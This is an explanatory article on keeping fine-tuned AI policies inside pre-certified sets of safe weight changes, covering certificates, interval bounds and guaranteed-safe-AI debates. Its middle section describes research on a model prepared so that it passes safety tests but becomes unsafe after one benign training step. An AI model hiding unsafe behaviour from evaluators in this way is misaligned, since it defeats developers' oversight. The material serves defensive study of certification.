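# Keeping fine-tuned AI policies inside a pre-verified envelope of allowed changes

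## What it means to bound an update in advance

Bounding an update in advance means working out, before retraining an AI model, a set of changes that provably preserve a stated safety property, and then allowing only changes from that set. After testing a model, developers keep changing it to add a task, correct a fault, or adapt a general model to one customer's documents. The usual way to maintain a safety claim is to test again after every change. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out that full re-validation is often impractical because it takes too much computation or time, or needs data that the developer no longer has. A bound fixed beforehand would replace many rounds of testing with one large piece of work at the start.

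### Policies, specifications and envelopes

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does or says. A robot's policy maps sensor readings to motor commands, and a language model's policy maps the text so far to probabilities for the next fragment of text. The policies discussed here are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on their weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on additional data. These definitions follow the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), except for "base model", which the report uses for the product of the first stage of training. Here the base model is whichever model the developer verified, however much training it has already had, and an update is any change to its weights after verification.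 If θ is the full list of weights and u is the changes, the updated model has weights θ + u.

A specification is a precise statement of what the policy must or must not do. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) list every situation in which at least one available action could lead directly to harm, and count a policy as safe if its top-scoring action is safe in all of them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead use a function φ to score the model on each example, where lower is better, and require the average score over a given source of data not to exceed a limit δ. This requirement is weaker than it may look, because if φ is an error rate and δ is 0.01, a policy can fail on one input in a hundred and still comply. The average also doesn't show which inputs those are.

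An envelope is the set of weights, behaviours or system states within which the specification is supposed to hold. A certificate is the evidence that it does hold there: a proof, or a statistical bound with a stated confidence, covering every member of the envelope. For an envelope T of weights and an average-case specification, the certificate has to establish that

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

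where E denotes the average over inputs x and correct answers y. Testing a few members of T cannot establish this, since T normally has infinitely many. In return, the guarantee does not depend on the training data or the training method. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require it to hold even when an adversary picks the fine-tuning data. They do not require the updated model to be any good at its new task, and they note that a set containing only the base model's own weights satisfies the definition while permitting no update at all. Much of the technical work therefore goes into making envelopes large.

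Statistical certificates are needed because nobody can compute a model's average score over all the data it might receive. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and the developer draws 10,000 independent examples. To be 99 percent confident that the true average is at most δ, the developer needs a measured average about 0.015 below δ. This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true one. To cover a whole envelope, the developer has to apply the margin to an upper limit on the scores of all the models in it, not just to one model's score.

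### The argument in four premises

The case for keeping a guarantee through an update has the following form.

1. The base model meets the specification.
2. Every member of the envelope meets the specification.
3. The update stays in the envelope.
4. The specification and the conditions of use remain those that the proof covers.

If all four premises hold, the updated policy meets the specification in use. The reasoning is valid, so any doubt about the conclusion must be about the premises.

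Premise 2 includes premise 1, because the base model belongs to its own envelope, but premise 1 is listed separately because everything else depends on it. An update on an empty dataset leaves the weights unchanged, so no update method can be safe in the required sense unless the base model already complies. If it does not, the algorithm of Anisimov and colleagues returns an empty region and stops.

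Their main theorem illustrates the premises. It assumes that the starting policy passes a safety test (premise 1) and that the verification procedure gives a sound lower bound on safety across a whole region of weights (premise 2). Their training procedure moves the weights back into the region after every step (premise 3). For premise 4, the theorem assumes a finite list of situations and a system that always takes its top-scoring action. This last assumption is easy to overlook, but if an operator instead has the system sample actions according to their probabilities, it may take an unsafe action even though its top choice is safe and its weights have not changed.

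Premises 3 and 4 can fail independently. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) treats a network altered by further training as a separate problem from an unchanged network that has to handle a wider range of inputs. The specification itself can also be wrong. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which concerns small networks that a language model writes to carry out known rules, gives the example of an outdated tax schedule, which the method certifies as readily as a current one. Such networks fail silently outside their stated domain, so the paper concludes that a guard on the inputs must ship with them. No limit on the weights can replace that guard.

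### A worked example

Suppose a policy scores two actions and chooses the higher-scoring one. On some input, the safe action scores 5.0 and the unsafe action 3.0, a gap of 2.0. Suppose the gap changes by at most 4 per unit of weight change, where the size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. An update of length d can then shrink the gap by at most 4d, so the safe action stays ahead if 4d is less than 2.0, or d is less than 0.5. For this input, the set of all weights less than 0.5 away from the base model's weights is an envelope, and the calculation 2.0 / 4 = 0.5 is its certificate.

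Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove the general version for classifiers. Any weight change that makes a network drop a correct answer must satisfy

gap ≤ √2 × L × length of the change,

where L, the Lipschitz constant, is the greatest rate at which the whole list of scores can move per unit of weight change. The factor √2 allows for one score falling while its rival rises. An L of about 2.8 gives the rate of 4 used above.

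On an input that was not on the developer's list, the gap in favor of the safe action might be only 0.2. At the same rate, a change of 0.2 / 4 = 0.05 is enough to close this gap if it points in the direction that closes it fastest. An update of length 0.3 passes the developer's check and leaves the first input with a gap of at least 0.8, but it can take the second from 0.2 to −1.0, so that the policy chooses the unsafe action. The certificate is still correct because it did not cover the second input. The theorem of Evans and Tanner also applies to one input at a time, and both the gap and the rate can vary between inputs. For example, when only the final layer changes, L equals the length of the vector of features entering that layer, so an input that produces large features also has a high rate.

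The example depends heavily on knowing the rate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that, for changes to a network's input, even a large gap is no evidence of robustness unless the rate of change is known. The same holds for changes to weights, where a gap of 20 with a rate of 1,000 tolerates a change of only 0.02. For language models, the rate is usually unknown. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of argument to bound the change in the share of unsafe replies by a constant times the length of the weight change, but it does not estimate the constant and warns that it may be large. It also notes that an update too small to make a model much worse is too small to make it much better. The bound therefore shows that the updated model is close to the starting model, which establishes safety only if premise 1 holds.

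A distance limit also rules out some harmless updates. An update past the limit can flip the policy's choice, but it may instead point in a direction that leaves the choice unchanged.

### Three places for a bound

A developer can place the bound on the weights, on the policy's output probabilities, or on the states and actions of the running system.

The worked example put the bound on the weights. A common variant is the weight box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. Premise 3 can then be checked by comparing each weight with its limits, without running the model. Premise 2 is harder to establish because it requires inferring from the weights how the model behaves on every input that the specification covers.

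Low-rank fine-tuning, a popular way to restrict weight changes, does not by itself provide an envelope. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds to each chosen weight matrix a low-rank matrix, the product of two thin ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, the counting rule in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 65,536 trained numbers instead of almost 16.8 million. The change can still be large, because nothing in the method limits how large the added matrix may grow. Low rank also does not protect individual inputs. Evans and Tanner calculate the smallest change to a single layer that produces a chosen change in output, and find that its rank need not exceed the number of inputs affected, so a rank-one matrix can be enough to alter the answer to one question.

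A bound on output probabilities limits how far the updated policy's behaviour may differ from a reference policy's. The permitted zone is called a trust region. Such a bound is closer to what a safety claim is about than a bound on weights, since two models with very different weights can behave alike. But output probabilities are defined only for a given input, so premise 3 becomes a claim about every input the model will receive, including those nobody has tried.

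The usual yardstick for such a limit is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

with the sum running over all outcomes x. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Suppose the base model takes the safe action with probability 0.9 and the unsafe one with probability 0.1, and an update makes the two equally likely. The divergence of the updated policy from the base model is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. With the two distributions swapped, it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37. A limit of 0.4 nats would thus permit this update or forbid it depending on the order, so any stated limit has to specify one. Rare events also weigh very little. If the probability of the unsafe action rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, the divergence of the updated policy from the base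 model is only about 0.014 nats.

With a bound on states or actions, the policy may change in any way, and separate machinery constrains what the system does. A shield replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one; in a Simplex architecture, a verified fallback controller takes over while the system can still recover. The machinery must then enforce Premise 3 throughout operation instead of once per update. Anisimov and colleagues object that this leaves the updated policy itself uncertified and can hide that it no longer behaves safely on its own. An operator who cares only about what the whole system does may accept that, provided the machinery is always present and working.

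### Hard constraints and soft penalties

Fine-tuning pushes the weights wherever the new task rewards them for going, so something has to keep premise 3 true during training. A hard constraint does this by projection. After each training step, the procedure checks whether the weights have left the permitted set and, if so, moves them back to a point inside it. For a limit γ on distance, Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, use the formula

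W = W₀ + (Ŵ − W₀) / max(1, ‖Ŵ − W₀‖ / γ),

where W₀ is a layer's original weight matrix, Ŵ the matrix that training proposes, and the double bars denote length. If the limit is 0.5 and the proposed change has length 0.8, the formula divides the change by 1.6 and brings it back to exactly 0.5. In a weight box the step is simpler still. A weight of 1.20 with a permitted range of 0.05 either way, which training wants to move to 1.31, stops at 1.25.

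A soft penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows as the weights move away from their starting values. This discourages large moves but does not rule them out. Suppose that moving one weight lowers the loss on a new task by 10 per unit of distance, and that the penalty is 10 times the square of the distance. Training to the optimum then moves the weight by 0.5, where the benefit of a further step equals the added penalty. If another dataset provides a benefit of 20 per unit, the same penalty lets the weight move by 1.0. A penalty tuned on one dataset therefore does not guarantee the same limit on the next, whereas a bound set in advance has to hold for all of them.

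Gouk and colleagues add that in deep learning, a penalty may not correspond to any hard limit. In linear models with well-behaved objectives, every penalty strength corresponds to some hard limit, but only at the optimum. People who fine-tune neural networks generally stop when accuracy levels off, which may be well before the training objective has settled, and the correspondence then breaks down. Gouk and colleagues were studying accuracy, not safety, and found that the hard constraint often improved it. When they fine-tuned a standard image network to recognise aircraft models, it reached 69.6 percent accuracy with the limit enforced by projection and 60.2 percent with a penalty on the same kind of distance.

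Anisimov and colleagues compared the safety of a soft penalty and a hard limit in a small grid world where an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. Their soft method was elastic weight consolidation, which gives larger penalties for changing the weights that mattered most to the old task. After training on a second lake, the penalised policies still chose safely in 94 percent of the first lake's dangerous positions, averaged over ten runs, but only 60 percent of their crossings were free of unsafe moves. The policies whose weights were confined to a box scored 100 percent on both measures. Both groups mastered the second lake completely, so the hard limit did not reduce performance on the new task in this very small setting.

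A soft penalty can still support a guarantee if someone checks the outcome. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) penalises changes to the internal components of a language model that its method identifies as responsible for refusing harmful requests. By its theorem, if the penalised quantity ends up no larger than ε, the average probability of refusal has moved by at most a constant times √ε. The developer can check this condition only by measuring the quantity after training, and the resulting guarantee covers only that update. Tight guarantees are also hard to achieve, because the square root means that halving the permitted loss of refusals requires cutting the penalised quantity to a quarter.

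## What has to be established about the base model

A developer can support premise 1, that the base model meets the specification, with a proof over a complete list of cases, a statistical bound from a random sample, or a battery of behavioural tests. These methods differ in how many cases they cover and in whether they support any claim about the model after its next update.

### Proof over a complete list

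When the specification concerns a finite list of cases, the developer can run the policy on each one and check its choice against the specification. If the list has 200 dangerous positions and the policy chooses safely in all 200, the developer has proved that the policy meets the specification in those positions, with no sampling error. Anisimov and colleagues do this with their list of unsafe actions.

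Such a proof can still fail to apply to the system in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which concerns structured arguments that a system is safe enough, evaluates formal verification by the soundness of the proofs, the quality of the tools, the coverage of critical properties, and the match between the verified model and the implemented system. A developer can easily lose that match, for example by rounding a network's weights to save memory after verifying it.

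Language models have too many possible inputs to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts just ten fragments long. Any list of prompts is therefore incomplete, and a proof over it covers only the prompts listed.

### Bounds from a random sample

A random sample can support a claim about inputs that nobody has tried. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires the developer to add a margin of

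√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

to the measured average, where N is the number of independent examples and β is the accepted chance that the resulting bound is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.01, the margin is 0.048, so a model that fails on 1 percent of the sample gets a certified failure rate of at most 5.8 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The margin also grows if the developer uses the sample to choose between models: picking the best of 20 versions on the same 1,000 examples raises it to 0.062, because each version had its own chance of a lucky score.

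Hoeffding's margin is of little use for rare failures, since a margin of one in a million would take about 2.3 trillion trials. A record with no failures supports a much tighter bound. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of N independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. For p equal to one in a million, this chance drops to 1 percent at about 4.6 million trials, so a developer needs about that many failure-free trials to claim, with 99 percent confidence, a failure rate below one in a million. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 6.6 million.

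*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver's intervention, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The confidence in that conclusion is only 63 percent, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

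Redundancy can reduce the number of trials needed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n uses and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Two components that each fail at most once in a thousand uses would then fail together at most once in a million. About 4,600 trials of each component without a failure would establish its individual limit with 99 percent confidence. But this calculation requires independence, and two neural networks trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs. Testing directly how often they fail together would again take millions of trials.

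All of these figures assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the system receives in use. In the car example, human drivers might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the bound would no longer apply. The problem is harder for language models because users choose the inputs, and some users are trying to break the model. OpenAI and outside testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A failure rate of one in a million random prompts gives little protection when someone can search for a failing prompt and share it.

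### Batteries of tests

Most of the evidence about the safety of language models comes from fixed sets of test prompts and from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. AdvBench, for example, is a set of 500 harmful instructions. These are not a random sample of the harmful requests that a model will receive, so a model's score on them supports no numerical claim about other prompts. If they were a random sample and a model responded safely to 97.5 percent of them, Hoeffding's inequality would put its true rate of safe responses to harmful requests at 90.7 percent or more, with 99 percent confidence.

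Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, a standard set of tests at level 2, and automated red-teaming at level 4. They count only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees. Level 9 requires an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold, relative to a model of the world. A formal proof of safety is the case where this bound is zero.

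### Why tests cannot certify the next update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of black-box testing of a base model can justify expecting a small, harmless update to leave it much as it was. Black-box tests use only a model's inputs and outputs.

They start from a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input x and an output y that the model must not give in response. A model f is statically aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. Post-update alignment also depends on the data V used for the update. The model takes one gradient step,

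θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V),

which moves the weights θ in the direction that reduces the training loss L fastest, by an amount proportional to the step size α. The model is post-update aligned if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this step, for every α of zero or more. This is a demanding definition because it sets no upper limit on the step size. An envelope only has to cover changes up to its edge.

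The proof uses the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. Take a network whose last two layers multiply their input x by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. Choose any invertible matrix A, and replace W₂ with W₂A and W₁ with A⁻¹W₁. Since A and its inverse cancel,

(W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)x = W₂W₁x,

and the new network gives the same output as the old one on every input. The gradients differ, however, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of the other.

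The smallest possible case has one weight per layer. Network A has the weights 1 and 1, and network B has 0.1 in the first layer and 10 in the second. Both return their input unchanged, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart before training. Each then takes one training step on the input 1 with the correct answer 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. In network A, both weights rise to 1.1 and the output becomes 1.21. In network B, the first weight rises to 1.1 and the second to 10.01, so the output becomes 11.01.

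With two or more units between the layers, the choice of A can also control what happens on a different input. After one step on V, the output on an input x₀ is

f(x₀) − α[(x̄·x₀)W₂SW₂ᵀ + x̄ᵀW₁ᵀS⁻¹W₁x₀] + c,

where S = AAᵀ, x̄ is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it, and c does not depend on A. The matrix A had no effect on any output before the step, but now S and its inverse both appear. Bakman and colleagues show that a suitable S can give this expression any chosen value, including a forbidden one. So even a model that stays aligned after the update has a twin that answers every query identically beforehand and gives a forbidden answer afterwards. Unlimited testing of the base model cannot show which of the two the developer has.

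The formal proof covers only a single numerical output, squared-error loss, and an update to the last two layers. It also requires the model to make some error on the update data, and it excludes a few exact coincidences of direction. The paper states that the argument extends to other losses. In a second theorem, Bakman and colleagues show that, under similar conditions, the number of forbidden answers one step can release grows with the width h of the hidden layer, up to a limit of h − 1. The theorems prove that such twins exist, but they don't show that twins are likely to occur in practice.

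### A demonstration on language models

To find out whether large models can behave this way, Bakman and colleagues specially prepared a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model from Meta, and compared it with the ordinary version. Each model took one gradient step, with a step size of 10⁻⁴, on harmless data. The original update used 32 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. Other updates used different Alpaca examples, a second instruction collection called Dolly, or GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. A separate model, Llama Guard, then judged the responses to AdvBench, with these shares judged safe:

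| | Ordinary model | Prepared model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| After one step on the original Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| After one step on other Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.094 |
| After one step on Dolly | 0.987 | 0.223 |
| After one step on GSM8K | 0.975 | 0.923 |

Before the update, the two models scored 0.975 and 0.954, so a developer would have had little reason to treat them differently. The change extended beyond harmful requests. In a separate test of honesty, a prepared model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.549 to 0.062 after the original update. Further training did not restore safety, as the AdvBench score was still only 0.185 after 200 steps on the original examples.

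Updates on unrelated subjects are not necessarily safe, even though the effect with GSM8K was much weaker. In another version of the model, prepared for a step size of 10⁻³, one step on GSM8K raised the average AdvBench rating from 1.03 to 4.85, on a scale from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance with the harmful request.

The effect did not appear at a step size of 10⁻⁵. The prepared model scored 0.54 before the update and 0.53 after it, so it would have failed an ordinary safety test from the start. This shows that the researchers could not hide the behaviour at that step size with their method, but it is weak evidence that small steps are safe in general.

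Bakman and colleagues leave open whether hair-trigger behaviour ever arises naturally, and they do not claim that it is common in standard training. The ordinary Llama model was stable under all four updates, which is mildly reassuring, but one step is far less than a normal fine-tuning run, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken alignment more gradually. Bakman and colleagues also acknowledge that, unlike the twins in the theorem, their prepared language models do not match the originals on every input, so a broad enough test might expose the prepared ones. The danger is clearest for a developer who fine-tunes a model from a supplier they have no reason to trust, because a model prepared in this way could still pass the usual tests.

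### Why a certificate computed from the weights escapes the theorem

The twins in the proof have the same outputs but different weights, so a method that examines the weights can tell them apart. If the specification requires the two small networks to keep their output for the input 1 within 0.5 of its original value, the network with weights 1 and 1 can take any weight change shorter than about 0.32. In its twin, the limit is about 0.05, because a small change to the first weight gets multiplied by 10. The training step in the example has length 0.14 in the first network, which is inside that network's envelope. In the twin it has length 1.0, and projection would cut it to a twentieth of that.

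The same reasoning works for larger networks. If a hidden failure is outside the envelope, projection prevents the update from reaching it. If it is inside, the envelope contains a policy that breaks the specification, and a sound verifier will not certify the envelope. The gradients no longer matter, since the certificate covers every change in the envelope. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule, or the behaviour after the update.

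The theorem can still apply when the limit is on how far the weights move. If a developer chooses a limit of 0.3 because the base model passed its tests, the same limit applies to both twins, and it is too large for one of them. A certificate can also miss a failure on an input it does not cover.

### Whether alignment can be specified at all

Both proofs and tests require a definition of failure. Bakman and colleagues define O as a set of forbidden pairs, such as the question of how to make a bomb paired with any response that gives usable instructions. Nobody can list all such responses, so in the experiment a language model classifies which ones are unsafe. A bound based on these classifications limits harm only to the extent that they are correct.

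Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach called "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a quantitative bound showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model allows the verifier to check consequences, such as whether an action is likely to injure somebody, and not only which outputs follow which inputs.

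The proposal discusses how hard the specification is to write. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. Forbidding only advice that the system believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A measurable proxy for harm may be accurate in normal use but become inaccurate once a system optimises for it. The paper's scale for specifications runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited, tractable properties are at level 3.

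Critics doubt that this can work for the systems that matter most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, names Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the two most substantive critiques. A commenter on the post asks how anybody would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, or build a model of human psychology cautious enough for a proof to rely on. Another comment calls specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible". It adds that monitoring a system in operation is an excellent idea, but would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.

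The objection about monitoring is easier to answer. A proof relative to a world model holds only while the model is accurate, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for signs that it is not, with a trustworthy backup system ready to take over. They also calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a real-world probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37 percent. In a related exchange, a critic said advocates expect proofs of a zero failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may include probabilities of harm, so the aim is a quantified limit on that probability.

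The replies about specification itself are less complete. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to their approach. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates disagree. They also note that engineers can sometimes specify a whole system when they cannot specify its parts. For example, a rule against collisions can be precise even if nobody can define correct object recognition. These arguments are persuasive for cars and for their example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, but they leave manipulation and harmful advice undefined. A developer can still certify a narrower property, such as never sending a payment without approval, but must then limit the safety claim to that property.

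The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, initially under Dalrymple, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a framework for verifying what the AI does. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped the machine-learning part of the programme because frontier models had improved faster than expected and seemed likely to gain many of the intended abilities without a dedicated team.

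Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview adds that the agency cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, partly because the programme could no longer assume that high-risk AI might be kept from open release. As of December 2026, ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will then attack that software. The programme ends in late 2027.

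ARIA's change moves the work to problems where specifications are easier to write. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, and engineers can state what a firewall must block far more precisely than what a chatbot must not say. ARIA did not say it made the change because alignment is impossible to specify, so the change does not prove the critics right. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

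## Certifying a region of weights

The most direct way to certify a region of weights is to run the network once with a range of values in place of each weight, and check that even the worst combination of results complies. A developer cannot certify the region by testing its models one at a time.

### Interval bounds on weights

The method is called interval bound propagation. The region is a weight box, so each weight becomes an interval. To add two intervals, the procedure adds their lower limits and their upper limits. To multiply a weight between w₁ and w₂ by a value between x₁ and x₂, it calculates the four products of the endpoints:

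lowest product = min(w₁x₁, w₁x₂, w₂x₁, w₂x₂),

and the highest product is the maximum of the same four. Activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, need only be applied to each end of the interval. Working through the layers in this way gives a range for every output score.

*Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) gives the usual test for a classifier, which counts a box as safe if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class by a chosen margin. The calculation takes little compute. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) say in *Abstract Gradient Training* that each operation needs at most four times as much as ordinary arithmetic.

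The true range of each score always lies inside the computed one, so the test never approves an unsafe box. It can reject a safe one, however. Suppose a hidden unit has the value h = 1, and the policy gives the safe action a score of 1 × h and the unsafe action a score of 0.5 × h. An update may move each of the two weights by up to a in either direction, and changes in earlier layers may also move h by up to a. The lowest safe score is then (1 − a)(1 − a) and the highest unsafe score is (0.5 + a)(1 + a). Interval bounds certify the safe choice when

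(1 − a)² > (0.5 + a)(1 + a),

which simplifies to 3.5a < 0.5, or a < 0.143.

In fact, the safe action has the higher score for every a below 0.25. Both scores multiply the same positive h, so the action with the larger weight scores higher whatever h is, and the safe action has the larger weight when 1 − a is more than 0.5 + a. The interval calculation does not show this because it sets h to 1 − a in one score and 1 + a in the other, although h cannot have both values at once. Sosnin and colleagues warn that treating weights as independent in this way can make the computed ranges much too wide.

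In this example the developer can fix the error by subtracting one weight from the other before multiplying by h. The lowest possible gap is then (0.5 − 2a)(1 − a), which is positive up to the true limit of 0.25. But this works only for the last layer, and the same error arises wherever two later quantities depend on one earlier value. Faster formulas can give even looser bounds. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a version that describes each interval by its midpoint and radius, which suits large matrices but would certify the example only up to a = 0.133.

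The box can also come from the training process instead of being chosen by the developer. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses a box that contains every set of weights that training could have produced if up to k training examples had been different. Interval bounds then give an upper limit on how much those differences could change the model's loss on a given test input.

### Nested boxes over successive tasks

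The use of weight boxes to control updates goes back to *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022). Other researchers had already used certified regions of weights to verify Bayesian networks, which have a distribution over weights instead of one fixed set. Wołczyk and colleagues wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. One of their examples is an autonomous car that learns to drive in snow and then continues training in summer.

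To perform well on several tasks, a model must have weights in the overlap of the regions that are good for each task. Finding this overlap is NP-hard for regions of arbitrary shape, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method. For two boxes, it takes only one comparison per limit, but using boxes excludes any good weights outside them.

The InterContiNet algorithm learns each task in two phases. It first trains the weights as usual, with a formula that keeps them inside the box left by the previous task. It then holds these weights fixed, draws the largest box around them that fits inside the old one, and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy within the box reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. In one experiment on images of clothing, the network reached 95.3 percent accuracy on the first task. Setting the fraction at 95 percent would guarantee at least 0.95 × 95.3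 = 90.5 percent accuracy on that task, however long training continued.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested InterContiNet on handwritten digits, divided into five tasks of two digits each. When the network was given the pair each image belonged to, its average accuracy after all five tasks was 98.9 percent, against 97.0 percent for the best method without a guarantee. When it had to choose among all ten digits, its accuracy was 40.7 percent, against 49.4 percent for the best alternative and 98.5 percent for a network trained on all the digits together. On a set of small photographs, with the task given, InterContiNet scored 72.6 percent. The best alternative, which penalises changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights, scored 93.0 percent.

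The guarantee was also far below the network's actual accuracy. With the chosen fraction set at only 5 percent, accuracy on the first clothing task stayed above 90 percent throughout training, but a developer relying on the certificate alone would have had to plan for accuracy below 5 percent.

### Searching for the largest safe region

InterContiNet searches for any valid box, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest one. They call a connected envelope around the base model's weights a locally invariant domain. Enlarging this region can improve the best model available for a new task but never worsen it, because all the old options remain.

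Finding the largest region of any shape is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to boxes and use interval bounds in place of the true worst case. Both simplifications are on the safe side. They can make the region smaller than necessary, but they do not admit a model that fails the specification on the examples used. The search works with the expression

size of the box + λ × (δ − worst-case average score),

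where δ is again the highest acceptable average. The search alternates between two steps. It adjusts the limits of the box to increase the expression, then adjusts the penalty weight λ, which goes up while the worst case exceeds δ and down while there is room to spare. This is a primal-dual method, a standard way to optimise something under a constraint.

Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search has no slope to follow. The search instead uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A separate calculation then checks the finished box against actual accuracy, because the search can stop at a box that slightly violates the limit.

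A larger box did not always leave more room for learning a second task. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room had appeared early. Later steps mainly widened the limits on weights that hardly affected the output. For example, a box that is 0.01 wide in one weight and 1,000 wide in another has ten times the area of a box that is 1 wide in both, but it is useless if the new task needs the first weight to change by more than 0.01. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes at intervals during the search, certify each one, and use whichever suits the new task best.

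To keep an update inside the box, the developer clips each weight to its limits. After a second task, the developer computes another box and keeps the intersection. If the first box allows a weight to lie between 1.15 and 1.25 and the second allows 1.18 to 1.32, later updates must keep it between 1.18 and 1.25. The intersection needs no new proof because it lies inside both certified boxes, but it can only shrink as tasks accumulate. A developer who has kept some of the old data can avoid this shrinkage by computing a new box around the current weights that satisfies all the tasks together.

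Averaging models from different certified regions can produce a model outside all of them. If one certified box allows a weight between 1.0 and 1.1 and another allows 2.0 to 2.1, averaging a model from each gives a weight between 1.5 and 1.6, which is in neither box. For this reason, *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* requires a new verification whenever a server combines regions that several parties certified separately.

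Some knowledge of the next task helps a great deal. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a small "lookahead" sample from that task to estimate which weights it will need, and freeze the rest. In the ten-digit test, an ordinary box allowed an average accuracy of only 20 percent on the second task. With lookahead data, average accuracy rose to 73 percent when 82.5 percent of the weights were frozen, but fell to 7 percent or less when 95 percent were frozen. Without lookahead data, the best average from freezing weights was 39 percent. Results varied widely across the 15 runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points in the better settings. The lookahead sample affects only which box the search chooses, so it does not weaken the certificate for the old task. But the developer has to know roughly what the next update will be for.

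The same paper reports tests on "foundation models". The researchers took embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text, from models by OpenAI, Voyage and others. They trained a single linear layer on these embeddings to recognise hate speech in one dataset, certified a box for that layer, and retrained it on five other datasets. A second set of tests involved classifying the sentiment of posts in several languages. Because the language models never changed, the certificates cover only a linear classifier on their embeddings, not a whole language model or the text it generates.

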